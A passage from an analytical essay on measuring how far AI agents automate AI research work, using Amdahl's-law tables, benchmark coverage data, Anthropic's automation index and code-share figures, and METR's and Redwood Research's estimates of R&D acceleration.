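The approximation breaks down when agents take over most of the work. Suppose they can do 80% of a team's hours and the other 20% takes as long as before. If agents make their part *k* times faster, the speed-up for the whole is

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/k}$$

| Speed-up on the automated 80% | Speed-up of the whole | Share of the new total taken by the other 20% |
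|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96% |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 100% |

If people still spend the original time on a fifth of the work, the same mix of work can't go more than five times faster, however good the agents become. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The table also shows why the weights go out of date. When the automated part runs ten times faster, its share of the total time falls from 80% to 29%. Making it another ten times faster would speed up the whole by only 35%, whereas halving the time for the remaining work would speed it up by 56%. A lab deciding what to improve next therefore needs the current shares.

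The limit of five assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work. A team with cheap agents may be able to run ten rough experiments instead of thinking hard about one, and the gain could then be larger. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer hints at how strict the limit is. A reader of Kwa's post on those figures considered the extreme case, in which engineers used to spend half their time on other work and coding could not replace any of it. Faster coding could then at most double their useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the limit is not that strict, that much of the extra code is worth little, or that the other work used to take much less than half of their time. The count of merged lines can't show which of these is true.

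### Work that no item records

A weighted score describes only the kinds of work in the basket. Let *q* be the fraction of a lab's development hours that goes to those kinds of work, and *S* the agent's hour-weighted score. If the agent can't do anything outside the basket, the share of all the hours it could take over is *qS*, and the most it could speed up the old mix is 1/(1 − *qS*):

| Weighted score | Basket covers all hours | Basket covers 80% | Basket covers 50% |
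|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 5.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 4.2 times | 1.9 times |

Improving a benchmark's coverage of engineers' work changes the estimated share only a little when the agent's score is low. At a score of 95%, it is the most important thing the evaluator can do, because the hours the benchmark leaves out then make up most of the work left for people.

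Someone has to choose a direction before any ticket exists. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in engineering as well as in research. The company tested smaller choices by finding 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It gave models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of comparisons and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%.

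The test deliberately used moments when the researcher had done badly. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall. The mix in real research is unknown, so neither 64% nor 20% can serve as a success rate for choosing directions. Choosing a direction may also take only minutes, so weighting by hours would give these decisions almost no weight even if someone recorded them.

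In a larger experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If this project became a benchmark task, the agents would get credit for the researchers' week of work, but the score would not account for the decision to study the question.

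Finding the problem is often a large part of the work too. A team may have spent days finding the fault that a finished ticket describes. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents all give the agent one fixed prompt and grade one set of outputs, while people usually go back and forth with a client or manager to settle the goal. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval supply only the files that the job needs. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and unrelated half-finished projects to its file system, which is closer to an office, but its designers made up these extra files. GPT-5's weaker results on shortened GDPval prompts suggest that agents do worse when they have to find the context themselves.

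There is some evidence on the other side. When an upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. This is a single success that the company chose as an example. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions also reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. However, another copy of Claude judged these sessions, and staff decided which problems to bring to Claude.

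Coordination is even harder to turn into test items. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. A language model assigned a sample of 10,288 tasks to the domains and skills in O\*NET. Two human annotators checked 90 of the assignments and agreed with about nine in ten. Wang and colleagues then compared the number of tasks in each area with the number of people who work in it and their total pay.

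Most of the tasks belong to computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Three other areas are also largely digital but appear far less often:

| Area of work | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers go where instructions are easy to write and results easy to verify.

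The concentration of benchmarks on programming matters less for AI development than for the whole economy, because much of AI development is programming. The shortage of management tasks still matters, since a lab's managers decide who works on what and which runs get the hardware. The gap in skills matters more. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although nearly every job does.

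Weights could correct an imbalance between areas if each area had plenty of items. But legal tasks make up only 0.3% of the 19,179 assignments, or about 58 across all 43 benchmarks, and giving so few items more weight would leave a small effective sample size.

Waiting for compute slows a project without taking any labour. Suppose a project takes ten working days, with four days of engineering work and six days of waiting for training runs. An agent that instantly did all of the engineer's work would have an hour-weighted score of 100%, but the project would still take six days, a speed-up of 1.67. Faster runs or more hardware would shorten those six days. A score that covers only labour can't show this limit, and weighting by delay would show it only if the evaluator recorded the order of the steps.

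### How labs measure the share directly

A lab can also measure AI's role in its own work directly, without a benchmark. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure for August 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads". Mint reports that more than 90% of the measured work has reached AL3 or higher. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic found none of the measured work to be fully autonomous.

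The index covers work that a ticket benchmark can't, because it doesn't need hidden tests. One weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the difficulty of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as well as the lack of a standard method. Slack messages and documents are also an incomplete record, since people settle some decisions by talking.

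Neither Mint nor Business Today reports how the index weights different pieces of work, which could change the result a great deal. If the index counts tasks and Claude mostly leads short ones, 26% of the tasks might be 10% of the hours. If it counts hours, the 26% is already a weighted score, though based on judgement instead of tests. In either case a person supervises the work, so the hours freed are fewer than the hours Claude leads.

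Another measure is the share of code that Claude writes. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The count is conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Company leaders have said 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reaches production.

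This share overstates how much human work Claude replaced, because the total amount of code grew so much. If the code an average engineer merged per day in 2024 is 1 unit, the figure was 8 units by the second quarter of 2026. If 80% of that came from Claude, 1.6 units did not, so an engineer could have written as many lines as in 2024 while Claude's share rose from almost nothing to 80%. This probably didn't happen, since many engineers now write little code themselves, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

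People still have to review the code. Anthropic reports that this has become a new bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue. It has responded with an automated reviewer, and estimates from past records that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Automated review reduces the work for people, but it would have left most of those bugs for someone else to find.

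The same pattern appears outside the frontier labs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If both figures held for the same developers, each release would involve 2.15 times as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the software, but much of it was probably held up by steps that did not get faster. A benchmark that credits an agent with finished pull requests would capture the rise in coding activity but not show that releases rose far less.

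OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, high-level planning was still only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Counting the text agents produce for each kind of work is closer to measuring token use than share of labour, and it would miss planning that takes few words.

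### From a share of labour to the pace of progress

The last kind of direct measure is whether models are improving faster, as they should be if agents have taken over much of the work. The most detailed attempt to check this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR compared the growth of benchmark scores before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Growth was 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

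Earlier figures were lower. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR says its figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. So the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 reflects extra data and does not show that research sped up between the two reports.

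*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The scores come mainly from tasks with clear answers, a limitation they share with ticket benchmarks. If models improved faster on checkable tasks than on judgement, the pace of progress would look too high for the same reason that a weighted score does.

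Even so, the estimate can be compared with the automation index, which has Claude leading 26% of the work. If that work took no human time, the old mix of work would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. METR attributes an acceleration of about 1.7 times to AI, which would require agents to save about 42% of the work. The two figures use different units, but the gap suggests that much of the gain comes from work that people and Claude do together. METR's interviews support this, since staff said that research speeds up mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions.

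Any score that counts only completed items has a serious problem, because it gives no credit for partial help. An agent that halves the time an engineer needs for a ticket but can't finish it alone gets nothing, whether the evaluator counts tickets, hours or dollars. METR (2026) raised a related objection in its May review of a February risk report from Anthropic, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

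The effect of a labour share on progress also depends on the rest of the research process, including experiments. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce 4 times as much as they could without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

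Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that progress would double once researchers' labour was about 5 times faster, and reads the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project as putting the figure at around 8. These positions can be compared by assuming that progress grows as a constant power of labour speed, which is the version of Hulten's theorem that applies to large changes when the elasticity of substitution is 1. The power then equals labour's cost share:

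| Position | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied cost share of labour | Progress if labour is 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 43% | 2.0 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood reads it | 8 times | 33% | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's estimate, taking 4 times as the observed gain | 40 times | 19% | 1.4 times |

A weighted score of 80% on a basket that covered all of the labour would correspond to a fivefold speed-up in that labour. Overall progress would then be twice as fast by Redwood's estimate, or 40% faster by Anthropic's. No choice of weights for the tickets can settle this disagreement, which is about experiments and hardware. METR's newer data fit Redwood's position better. But if Redwood is right, the staff who now report working about 12 times faster can't all be right, because Redwood's exponent would then predict progress at 2.9 times the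 old pace, near the top of the range that METR considers plausible.

### When to prefer weights, and what to add to them

For estimating a share of labour, the evidence favours weighting tasks by hours or pay over using the unweighted pass rate when agents succeed less often on larger tasks. METR's tests show this trend in software, and Wang and colleagues found that agents' success in software engineering dropped sharply as tasks involved more steps. They counted steps because human completion time depends on the worker's ability as well as the task's difficulty. This isn't a problem when hours are used to measure paid labour, because a lab pays its slower engineers too. Where success doesn't depend on size, as in the 2026 results from the Remote Labor Index, the pass rate is adequate and more precise.

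On coverage and assistance, a weighted score has no advantage over a pass rate. Both ignore the choice of direction and give zero credit for halving an engineer's time. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. This dependence is a weakness. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, judged that the public one understated the acceleration overall.

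Staff surveys alone do not fill the gap. METR's May review found that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

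A lab could measure coverage with a small survey that picks working hours at random across its staff, asks each person what they were doing in that hour, and checks whether the benchmark contains that kind of work. With 400 sampled hours, a finding that 55% are covered would have a margin of error of about 5 points. An agent with a weighted score of 60% could then take over about 33% of the lab's hours, or more if it can do some of the uncovered work. Respondents could also estimate how long the work would take with an agent's help. This would capture assistance that pass-or-fail grading misses, although METR's trials suggest that the estimates will be too optimistic.
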